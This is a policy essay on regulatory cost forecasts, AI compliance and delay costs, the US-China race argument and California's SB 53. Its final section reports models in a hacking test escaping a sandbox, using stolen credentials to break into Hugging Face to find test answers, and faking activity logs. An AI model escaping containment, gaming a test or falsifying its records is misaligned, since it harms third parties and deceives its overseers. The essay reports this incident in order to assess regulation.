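Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, did this for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost came within 25% of it. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, accurate for 5 and too low for only 2, and they could not classify the other 6. (Their abstract gives 6 rules as too low, but their table shows that this is the number for cost per unit of pollution removed.)

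Regulators made these forecasts themselves. If they had wanted their rules to look cheap, most of their errors should have been underestimates of cost rather than overestimates.

Industry's forecasts of what rules will cost have a worse record than regulators' forecasts. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviewed ten surveys that compared predicted costs with actual costs. In one of them, from 1997, Hart Hodges examined predictions for 12 rules, mostly made by industry. All 12 predictions were too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost. An earlier survey, by a consulting firm in 1980, found that industry had overestimated capital costs for four rules out of five, and the regulator for three out of five. Before Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, industry had predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton. Harrington and colleagues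 reported that a permit to emit a ton cost about $150 by early 1999.

Hodges's result probably makes industry look worse than it is. Harrington and colleagues pointed out that he sometimes compared one forecast with a later forecast, and that he did not always check whether a rule had achieved its intended reduction. But a company has a motive to exaggerate the cost of a rule it opposes, so a regulator has good reason to suspect that the company's estimate is too high.

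Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, later reported 34 more comparisons, which cover benefits as well as costs.

| Forecasts | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| US Office of Management and Budget, 2005, cost | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Morgenstern, cost | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Morgenstern, benefits | 10 | 6 | 6 |
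| Hodges, mainly industry's forecasts of cost | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Morgenstern describes only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. That caution is justified, because nine of the ten overestimates of cost come from two programmes, one setting efficiency standards for household appliances and the other lending money for sewage treatment. The overestimated benefits should concern supporters of regulation. For example, a rule meant to reduce salmonella in eggs had no detectable effect on illness.

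### Why a majority of high forecasts may not mean bias

Simpson shows that the average ratio of forecast to actual cost can mislead even when the forecasts are fair. People who argue that regulation is always cheaper than predicted often quote this average. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, a fair forecast is 100. The ratio is 2 if the rule costs 50 and two-thirds if it costs 150. The average ratio is therefore 1⅓, as though the forecaster had exaggerated by a third.

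Counting how many forecasts were too high has a similar weakness. If most rules turn out cheap and a few extremely expensive, forecasts that are correct on average will be too high for most rules.

Simpson compared forecast costs with actual costs for 18 rules that had usable figures. If forecasts are unbiased, a graph of one against the other should follow a straight line through zero with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.95, and the difference from 1 was well within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that regulators are unbiased, because the sample was small and only one rule came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Individual forecasts were still often badly wrong: one was 11 times the actual cost, and another was about a fifth of it.

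A rule that depends on technology nobody has built yet can cost far more than its sponsors expect. The EPA required fuel companies to blend in increasing amounts of biofuel, and assumed that advanced biofuels would be available on time, but they weren't. In 2013 the price of the credits that companies used to comply exceeded the agency's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%, according to a study in Morgenstern's review. Speculation may have pushed up the price, but the agency still had to relax the rule.

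### Why forecasts go wrong

New technology is the most familiar reason that cost forecasts turn out too high. In 1986, when officials estimated the cost of phasing out ozone-depleting CFCs, nobody had a commercial method for making the substitute HFC-134a. Within a few years, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. Sometimes the innovation is very simple. Officials who proposed a limit on a pesticide residue in cattle expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers found other ways to meet the limit and destroyed three.

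Companies also find unexpected ways to comply. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) examined studies of 13 EPA rules in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* and found that, for nearly 70% of the rules, companies had complied in substantially different ways than the agency expected.

But a rule can turn out cheap because companies don't fully follow it. American coke plants spent much less than expected on a 1976 rule to protect their workers, mainly because many did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues count such a rule as an overestimate of cost, although its benefits fell short too. Costs can also turn out low because the problem was already shrinking. Railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport, which helped cut about two million tons of sulphur dioxide emissions that forecasters had expected power stations to pay to remove.

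Opponents' cost forecasts can look too high because the opponents won a delay, which gave engineers time to find cheaper ways to comply. The same forecasts might have been close to correct if the rule had taken effect at once.

All these comparisons leave out some costs. They cover equipment, staff and running expenses, but seldom managers' attention, abandoned investments or products that never reached the market. The main harm from the 1962 drug law was the loss of new medicines, which would not have appeared in even a perfect record of companies' spending on paperwork. Past forecasts were exaggerated, which is a good reason to doubt predictions of ruinous compliance costs, but it is hardly any evidence about the harm from delay.

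### What AI rules cost to obey

The best public estimates of AI compliance costs cover the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not its separate rules for general-purpose models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs are 5 to 9% of the system's value.

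The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft law, forecast in the same year that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that the think tank had applied their worst-case figure far too widely, since it was meant for a company with no quality controls. It is too early to say which forecast was closer. Judging by the record of earlier rules, the Commission's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the think tank's is more likely too high than too low.

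Comparable figures for the American state laws are scarce, but the duties they impose give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose, pessimistically, that writing a safety framework, assessing risks, reporting incidents and dealing with an auditor take 20 specialists who each cost $400,000 a year. The total would be $8 million a year, or 1.6% of revenue for a developer just past the $500 million threshold. If that estimate were too low by the same factor as the worst underestimate in Simpson's sample, the real cost would be nearly $40 million, or 8% of revenue, a substantial expense for the smallest developers covered.

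These laws also cause little delay. A developer in California, for example, doesn't need permission to release a new model, so officials can't block the release out of fear of blame. In the formula for testing, T is close to zero, so the loss is roughly the cost of the staff. A critic can still argue that the documents prevent nothing and the money is wasted, but that is mainly an argument that the laws are futile.

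### What delaying AI would cost

A law that made developers wait for approval would be much closer to drug licensing. The FDA's average approval time for new drugs rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to rough figures that Grabowski and colleagues used. Most AI models would be out of date after 27 months.

The delay could also cost far more than the paperwork. If a new generation of models would add 0.5% to American output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year, holding it back for six months would cost $75 billion. That is thousands of times the pessimistic estimate of one developer's compliance costs.

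The medical argument is even stronger. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If AI research eventually prevented even 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay in reaching that point would lead to about 600,000 more deaths, and a 90-day delay to about 150,000.

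A 90-day hold could still be worthwhile if the danger were large enough. Suppose that some models could help a terrorist cause a pandemic that kills 20 million people, and that tests during the hold would catch half of these models in time. The hold would save lives on balance if a new model had more than a 1.5% chance of leading to such a pandemic. At 0.1%, it would cause far more deaths than it prevented. People who agree about the value of medicine may therefore disagree about holding models back only because they estimate this probability differently, and nobody knows how to measure it well.

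The figure of 150,000 lives is probably too high for a single hold. Drug trials take years, so delaying a model by 90 days would seldom delay a medicine by as much. Researchers could also keep using the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse, whereas German power companies replaced reactors with coal, which was much more dangerous. But repeated holds add up. If eight generations of models each had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, the eighth would arrive about two years late.

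Amodei's proposed waiting period works this way. Doctors and scientists could get each new model immediately, but progress would slow later. His proposal to let an agency block releases is closer to the 1962 law, and officials with that power would face the incentives Schmidt described.

Legislators could reduce the bias towards delay by making the agency publish how long each model has waited and what the public is missing. They could also restore something like the old 60-day rule, under which an application was approved automatically if the agency didn't respond in time. Automatic approval would be sensible for a model whose worst likely fault is bad tax advice, because the developer could correct the fault after release. It would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, particularly if the model was open-weight.

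## Does restraint hand the lead to a rival country?

When a government delays its own AI companies, foreign companies are free to continue, so many opponents of AI safety rules fear that another country, usually China, will build the most powerful systems first.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, gives two reasons to fear losing the lead to a rival country. First, Aschenbrenner expects AI far more capable than any human to bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. An authoritarian government could use that advantage to conquer other countries and control its own people. Second, he argues that two closely matched rivals will each abandon caution for fear of the other, whereas a country with a comfortable lead can slow down when the work becomes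 dangerous.

The argument about power is a jeopardy objection, and the argument about safety is a perversity objection. If the lead matters because it brings power, any delay from regulation is a loss. But if it matters because it allows time for safety work, someone has to use part of it for that work, and a compulsory wait is one way to do that.

Some AI companies that support regulation accept much of this argument. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape the rules that govern it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei still warned that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but he also called for slower progress. He and Aschenbrenner both want a democratic lead but disagree about how much of it a country can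 safely give up.

It is uncertain whether being first would bring lasting power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still dominated eastern Europe and built its own bomb. People who expect AI to be different argue that it could speed up its own development, so that a six-month lead would grow instead of shrinking, but no earlier technology offers a good test of that.

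### How far ahead is the United States?

In June 2026, as Moriarty reported, David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Independent estimates are similar.

The most detailed comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI estimates the difficulty of each test question and the ability of each model from the models' right and wrong answers. It can then look for the first American model that showed the same ability. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

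On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the gap looked more like two months. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's model tied with OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5 at 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results.

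Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chris McGuire, a China specialist, gave a similar figure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports a similar figure from Western experts. *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the widest range. The Chinese website Huxiu (2026) published the report in translation.

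| Source | Period or date | How far China is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Council on Foreign Relations | July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| *Red Lines* | 2026 | 3 to 12 months |
| Volz and Metz | September 2026 | About 6 months |

Other publications describe a much closer race. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the distance between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. These figures compare scores, which don't convert easily into months of lead. When two models get nearly every question right, their scores will be close even if one is far better at harder work.

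The gap is also wider for some dangerous abilities. In July 2026, British and American government testers measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32.2%, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

However, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the countries may now be nearer the bottom of the range. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

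### How much of the lead a wait would use

Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help build the next one. If all research stopped during that time, the wait would use up a large part of a lead this size.

| American lead | Share used by 60 days | Share used by 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 75% |
| 6 months | 33% | 50% |
| 8 months | 25% | 38% |
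| 9 months | 22% | 33% |
| 14 months | 14% | 21% |

By Sacks's figures, one wait would use up between about a fifth and a half of the lead. But research would continue during the wait, because engineers could keep working with the previous model. If they worked at 80% of the speed the new model would have allowed (an invented figure), a 90-day wait would set progress back by 18 days.

A wait that applies to every generation of models is a much bigger commitment. Let A be the lead in months, n the number of waits, d the progress that each wait costs, and s the share of that delay that the rival suffers too. Then

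remaining lead = A − n × d × (1 − s).

The next table starts from a lead of eight months and assumes that China does not slow down at all, so s is 0.

| Rule | Progress lost | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One 90-day wait, research continues at 80% speed | 0.6 months | 7.4 months |
| One 90-day wait, research stops | 3 months | 5 months |
| Four 90-day waits, research continues at 80% speed | 2.4 months | 5.6 months |
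| Four 90-day waits, research stops | 12 months | None: China is 4 months ahead |
| Disclosure and testing, no wait | Less than a week | Almost 8 months |

The race argument against repeated waits therefore depends heavily on how much a new model speeds up research. The more AI contributes to building its successor, the more a wait slows research. This is awkward for supporters of the wait, who want it because they expect that contribution to become very large.

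The last row is based on the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander started from the budgets of two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities and guessed that a large company would spend $25 million a year on similar work, about a thousandth of the cost of training a leading model. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would raise the figure to about 1% of training costs, and he added another 1% for outside audits and chip tracking. At the time, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, which Alexander estimated gave it a lead of one to two years. An extra 2% in costs would reduce the advantage in computing power from 10 times to about 9.8 times. By his conversion, that would shorten the lead by three to six days.

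The estimate is rough, and Alexander is sympathetic to AI safety regulation. But even if the rules added 10% to the cost of training, the same calculation gives a delay of only two weeks to a month. Current American and European laws don't require developers to wait, so the argument that these laws hand the lead to a rival country has to depend on added costs like these.

Chip export policy could affect the lead far more than safety rules. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that one proposal to sell advanced chips to China would leave the United States with only about twice China's computing power. He estimates that a fall from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months, which could eliminate it. He also criticises Sacks for citing the race with China as a reason to oppose safety rules while working to loosen controls on chip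 exports. Sacks could still be right about safety rules, but chip exports are a more pressing concern for anyone who wants to protect the lead.

Alexander does take the race argument seriously for rules on the use of AI. China may hope to win by putting slightly weaker models into factories, hospitals and drones sooner. Colorado's 2024 AI law required organisations that use AI for important decisions to carry out yearly assessments, which could discourage small businesses from using AI at all. Comparisons of the leading models would not capture that kind of burden.

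### The supersonic airliner

American politicians made a very similar argument about supersonic airliners. In the 1960s Britain and France were building Concorde, and the Soviet Union was building the Tupolev Tu-144. President Kennedy committed the United States to a rival aircraft in 1963. In September 1969 President Nixon decided to continue the programme, saying that supersonic airliners were coming anyway and that the question was whether the world's passengers would fly in American ones or in those of other nations.

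Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 of Boeing's planned aircraft, which suggested there was a market. But opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and in March 1971 Congress voted to end the funding. Nixon called the Senate's decision a severe blow to America's leadership in aerospace.

The supporters were right about who would win the race. The Tu-144 had first flown in 1968 and Concorde in 1969, and no American airliner competed with them. But winning was worth little. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national carriers, and the last one retired in 2003. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, and the model carried passengers for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. Both planes burned a lot of fuel. The United States also banned civil supersonic flights over its land in 1973, which closed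 many of the routes where they might have made money.

Boeing meanwhile sold many of its slower 747s and remained the world's leading airliner maker for about three more decades. The European manufacturer Airbus overtook it in yearly deliveries in 2003, but in the market for subsonic aircraft, which the 1971 vote had barely affected.

The race argument failed for the supersonic airliner because its supporters overestimated the value of building one first. That gives little reason to expect that the value of AI is also overestimated, since AI already has a great many paying customers. Critics of AI rules still have to show that what a rival would reach first is worth the risk of hurrying, and the orders for Boeing's supersonic aircraft suggest that early enthusiasm is poor evidence of that.

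### Biological weapons

Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, two months after he approved the airliner. He ordered the military to destroy its stockpile and kept only defensive research, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

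The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed many thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

The Soviet government did not follow the American example. One reason may be that Soviet officials could not verify American restraint. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. A country that stops work without letting anyone check takes on all the disadvantages of stopping but gives its rival little reason to stop too.

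It is much harder to show that the United States was worse off. The Soviet Union never attacked it with biological weapons, and American nuclear weapons deterred such an attack with or without an American biological arsenal. Nixon's advisers had thought biological weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal. Continued American work might also have taught poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

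Soviet scientists developed bacterial strains that resisted antibiotics, and American defences against them were weak. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure former Soviet laboratories and keep their weapons scientists in peaceful work. But an American offensive programme would probably not have prevented either problem.

The United States could tolerate being cheated because it had another deterrent. A country that fell behind in AI would have no such protection if Aschenbrenner is right that the most advanced AI would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other weapon. But if nuclear weapons would still deter a rival with better AI, one-sided restraint is much less dangerous than he fears.

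### Abiri's reply

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that deregulation fails even as a way to protect national security. Abiri calls the opposing view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

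Abiri argues against a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those percentages come from Stanford's 2025 index, which used ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They are weaker evidence than they seem because the rating scale has no natural zero. Only the difference between two ratings predicts the votes, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change no prediction but would make the percentage gap much smaller. Measured in months, the gap has varied a good deal since 2023 but has not disappeared.

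The rapid spread of AI can be used to answer the race argument, but it can also support the objection that regulation is futile. If China can reproduce an American capability within months, a lead is hard to keep, as Abiri says. But an American rule will then do little to stop that capability from spreading, because a Chinese company may soon release it anyway.

On the second assumption, Abiri relies largely on research about environmental rules, including the review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found only small effects on where industry operates. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. This evidence applies to rules that set a goal and let companies choose how to meet it. It can't show that a compulsory wait is harmless, because a company can't shorten the wait by inventing something. Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated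 markets also looks doubtful for AI. The United States has comparatively light AI rules, yet it had the most private investment of any country, $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's 2026 index as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

Abiri is most persuasive on the third assumption. An unsafe American model can hurt Americans, for example through a cyberattack, a biological weapon it helps to build, or a loss of control, and a rival can steal it. A safety rule therefore has some value to the country that adopts it even if no other country follows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule would halve the expected harm from American models from 20 to 10, but raise the chance of losing the lead to China by 5 percentage points. The rule is worth having unless losing the lead would do more than 200 in harm, ten times the expected harm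 from American models without the rule. Aschenbrenner might well say that it would. Abiri gives reasons to count the reduction of 10, but doesn't show that losing the lead would do little harm.

Abiri's title also points to a problem that his argument does not solve. Two countries can both be worse off when neither regulates, while each still fears being the only one that does. He concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play", but a government still has to decide what to do if its rival does not regulate.

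### What China requires of its developers

Chinese companies face AI rules too, although the race argument often assumes that only Western companies do. China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public. Every service must respect "core socialist values", and if a service could influence public opinion, the company must also register its algorithm with the government and complete a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test a model with at least 2,000 questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

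These rules are stricter than California's in one respect, because a Chinese company has to satisfy officials before it launches a chatbot. But they mainly cover political and social content, and they exempt models that a company uses only for its own research, so they probably do little to slow the work that matters most in a race to build the strongest AI.

China is now also paying attention to more dangerous uses. In October 2026 its government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). About a week later Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related material from the training of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to publish an open-weight model that was better at hacking than any existing model.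 The government's measures are still a draft, and Moonshot's decision was voluntary.

The evidence that the United States and China set their AI rules in response to each other is weaker than speeches on both sides suggest. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America should beat China by out-innovating it, without "European-style regulations", and President Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI safeguards as a threat to American leadership. Xi Jinping has told officials to seize the high ground in AI. The best example of a rule actually changing comes from China, where a 2023 draft would have required a licence for every service and demanded that AI output be true. The final version dropped both requirements. Abiri treats this as the Chinese form of the Regulation Sacrifice, and the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

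However, China's government had other reasons to relax the draft. Its economy was weak in 2023, officials were ending a long crackdown on technology companies, and nobody could have guaranteed that a chatbot would always tell the truth. Abiri acknowledges that scholars must infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

The evidence that caution spreads between countries is just as weak. Alexander suggests that American safety laws could strengthen the Chinese officials who want similar ones. China's draft export controls and Moonshot's decision came about three months after the British and American hacking tests. But the stated reason for the draft was the danger to infrastructure, defence and government systems, a danger China would have cared about anyway.

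### Whether China would slow down too

A rule that slows American companies could also slow Chinese ones, even without an agreement, because Chinese companies depend partly on American work. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from America through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

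American officials think this dependence is large. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. McGuire notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, and that the White House says Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. These officials have a political interest in saying so, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share. If the share were a third, s in the formula would be about 0.33, and a 90-day American delay would shorten the lead by 60 days.

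A rival that depends on copying can get close to the leader, but it can't overtake the leader by copying alone. A lead should therefore be easier to shrink than to eliminate. This should somewhat reassure people who worry about Chinese dominance, but it is less reassuring to those who worry that a close race will make both sides careless.

Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could sell a new model to the public during the 90 days it had to wait before using the model in its own research. Unless the rule also kept foreign AI companies from getting access, a Chinese laboratory could use the American model to speed up its research before the developer could, an advantage it would not get from an ordinary delay.

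An agreement with China could bring s close to 1, and then even repeated waits would barely shrink the lead. Volz and Metz reported low expectations of a serious accord when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Each side would also have to be able to check that the other was complying. A joint limit on the size of training runs would be fairly easy to monitor, because the largest runs are hard to hide. But nobody outside a company can see whether its engineers have started using a new model to build the next one. A joint 90-day wait would therefore need inspectors inside American and Chinese laboratories, whereas the 1972 treaty had no inspectors.

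## Predictions about AI safety laws and what has happened so far

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have been the first AI safety law in the United States. Supporters and opponents predicted its effects, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 is therefore only an indirect test of the predictions about SB 1047. Another indirect test is Europe, where companies have had to follow several stricter technology laws.

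### What people predicted in 2024

SB 1047 would have required the largest AI developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

OpenAI (2024) predicted in a letter to Wiener that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It also endorsed Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning of a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". NDTV reported that startups and venture capitalists said the bill could stifle innovation. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that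 it would hurt academic research and open-source software.

Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

Wiener replied to OpenAI that a company would gain nothing by leaving California, since the bill applied to any large developer doing business there. He added that the technology industry had also predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law, and that none occurred. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill because they thought the next generation of models could pose severe risks.

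Most opponents made jeopardy objections, because they feared for California's industry and research. Newsom made a perversity objection, since people who wrongly feel safe may take fewer precautions. Calling the dangers hypothetical is not a backfire objection. None of these forecasts included a number or a date, so nobody can say how many engineers would have had to leave California to confirm OpenAI's forecast.

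| Date | Who | Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI | SB 1047 would make engineers and entrepreneurs leave | Newsom vetoed it; no sign of an exodus under SB 53 |
| August 2024 | Lofgren | Companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California | No known case under SB 53 |
| August 2024 | Eight members of Congress | The dangers were hypothetical | Models had broken into outside companies, but caused no catastrophe |
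| August 2024 | Wiener | Companies would not leave | Right so far, but under a milder law |
| September 2024 | Newsom | SB 1047 could make the public feel falsely safe | Untested |
| September 2025 | Newsom | The AI industry would keep thriving under SB 53 | It did, during a worldwide boom |

### Companies stayed and investors kept paying

No developer that SB 53 covers appears to have left California because of it. When Newsom signed the law, 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were based in the state, according to Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies*. OpenAI is still in San Francisco, and in August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them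 for serious incidents.

OpenAI's request for a stricter version of SB 53 is good evidence that it can tolerate the law, because a company has little reason to ask a state to strengthen a law it is thinking of leaving to avoid. The request is weaker evidence that the law is good for the industry as a whole, because OpenAI had other motives. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and it needed to look responsible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also reported one expert's view that tougher rules could protect OpenAI's head start.

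Some well-known people and companies have left California, but the reasons given were not AI regulation. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas, and blamed a state law about gender identity in schools. Around the end of 2025, press reports linked the departure of several billionaires to a proposed tax on their wealth. Lofgren's worry about incorporation also mattered less than it seemed to, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already Delaware companies, as most large American startups are, and still did their work in San Francisco.

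Investment in AI did not collapse either. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI had raised more than $100 billion by the end of March. These sums don't rule out a small loss, because investors were putting large amounts into AI in many countries. Comparing California with Texas would not show whether there was one, because a Texan developer with Californian customers would probably have the same duties under SB 53.

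There is even less evidence about new companies. Most startups are below SB 53's revenue threshold, so the law gives them hardly any reason to stay out of the market. Startups have kept appearing, but that is little evidence about whether a law that covered them would keep them out.

### Safety plans and the first alleged breach

SB 53's supporters expected it to hold companies to their promises. Anthropic published its compliance plan in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. According to the website TensorFeed, OpenAI published a document in May 2026 that was written for the new laws. Each company also keeps a separate voluntary safety policy, which it can revise whenever it likes.

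The first public accusation that a company had broken the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published framework required special safeguards to prevent models with that rating from deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without them. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous on the point and that the company had no definitive way to measure such independence.

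California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation, and no fine under SB 53 has become public. The case still shows how a developer can weaken the law without breaking it. If its framework is ambiguous, the developer can choose the convenient reading after the model is finished.

SB 53 could also plausibly backfire by giving companies a reason to promise less, since the state can fine them for breaking their promises. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near certain danger points. The perversity objection could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that no company wanted to pause while its rivals continued. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to check whether companies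 weakened legally enforceable pledges more than other pledges.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them and confined them to a sandbox, a closed environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. KQED reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face and look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test. About 700 agents had taken part, according to Mission Local.

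SB 53 did not require any of this to be reported. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local drew wider attention to his answer in September.

The threshold is high. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls can count even if nobody is hurt. Some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds similar, but the law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out and requires the behaviour to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A test of hacking is arguably not a test of deception, so a bolder regulator might have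 asked for a report.

People who call SB 53 weak have a strong case here. The law was meant to keep the state informed about dangerous incidents, but it did not require a company to report one of the first known cases of AI models attacking another company without human direction. In the offset formula, the law's direct benefit D was close to zero for this kind of incident.

To show that SB 53 backfired, critics would need evidence that it made the intrusion more likely or kept it from becoming public. OpenAI and its rivals were testing models for hacking ability before the law existed, which weakens the argument that it encourages risky tests by requiring developers to assess their models' dangers. The law also did not discourage disclosure, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all made their incidents public.

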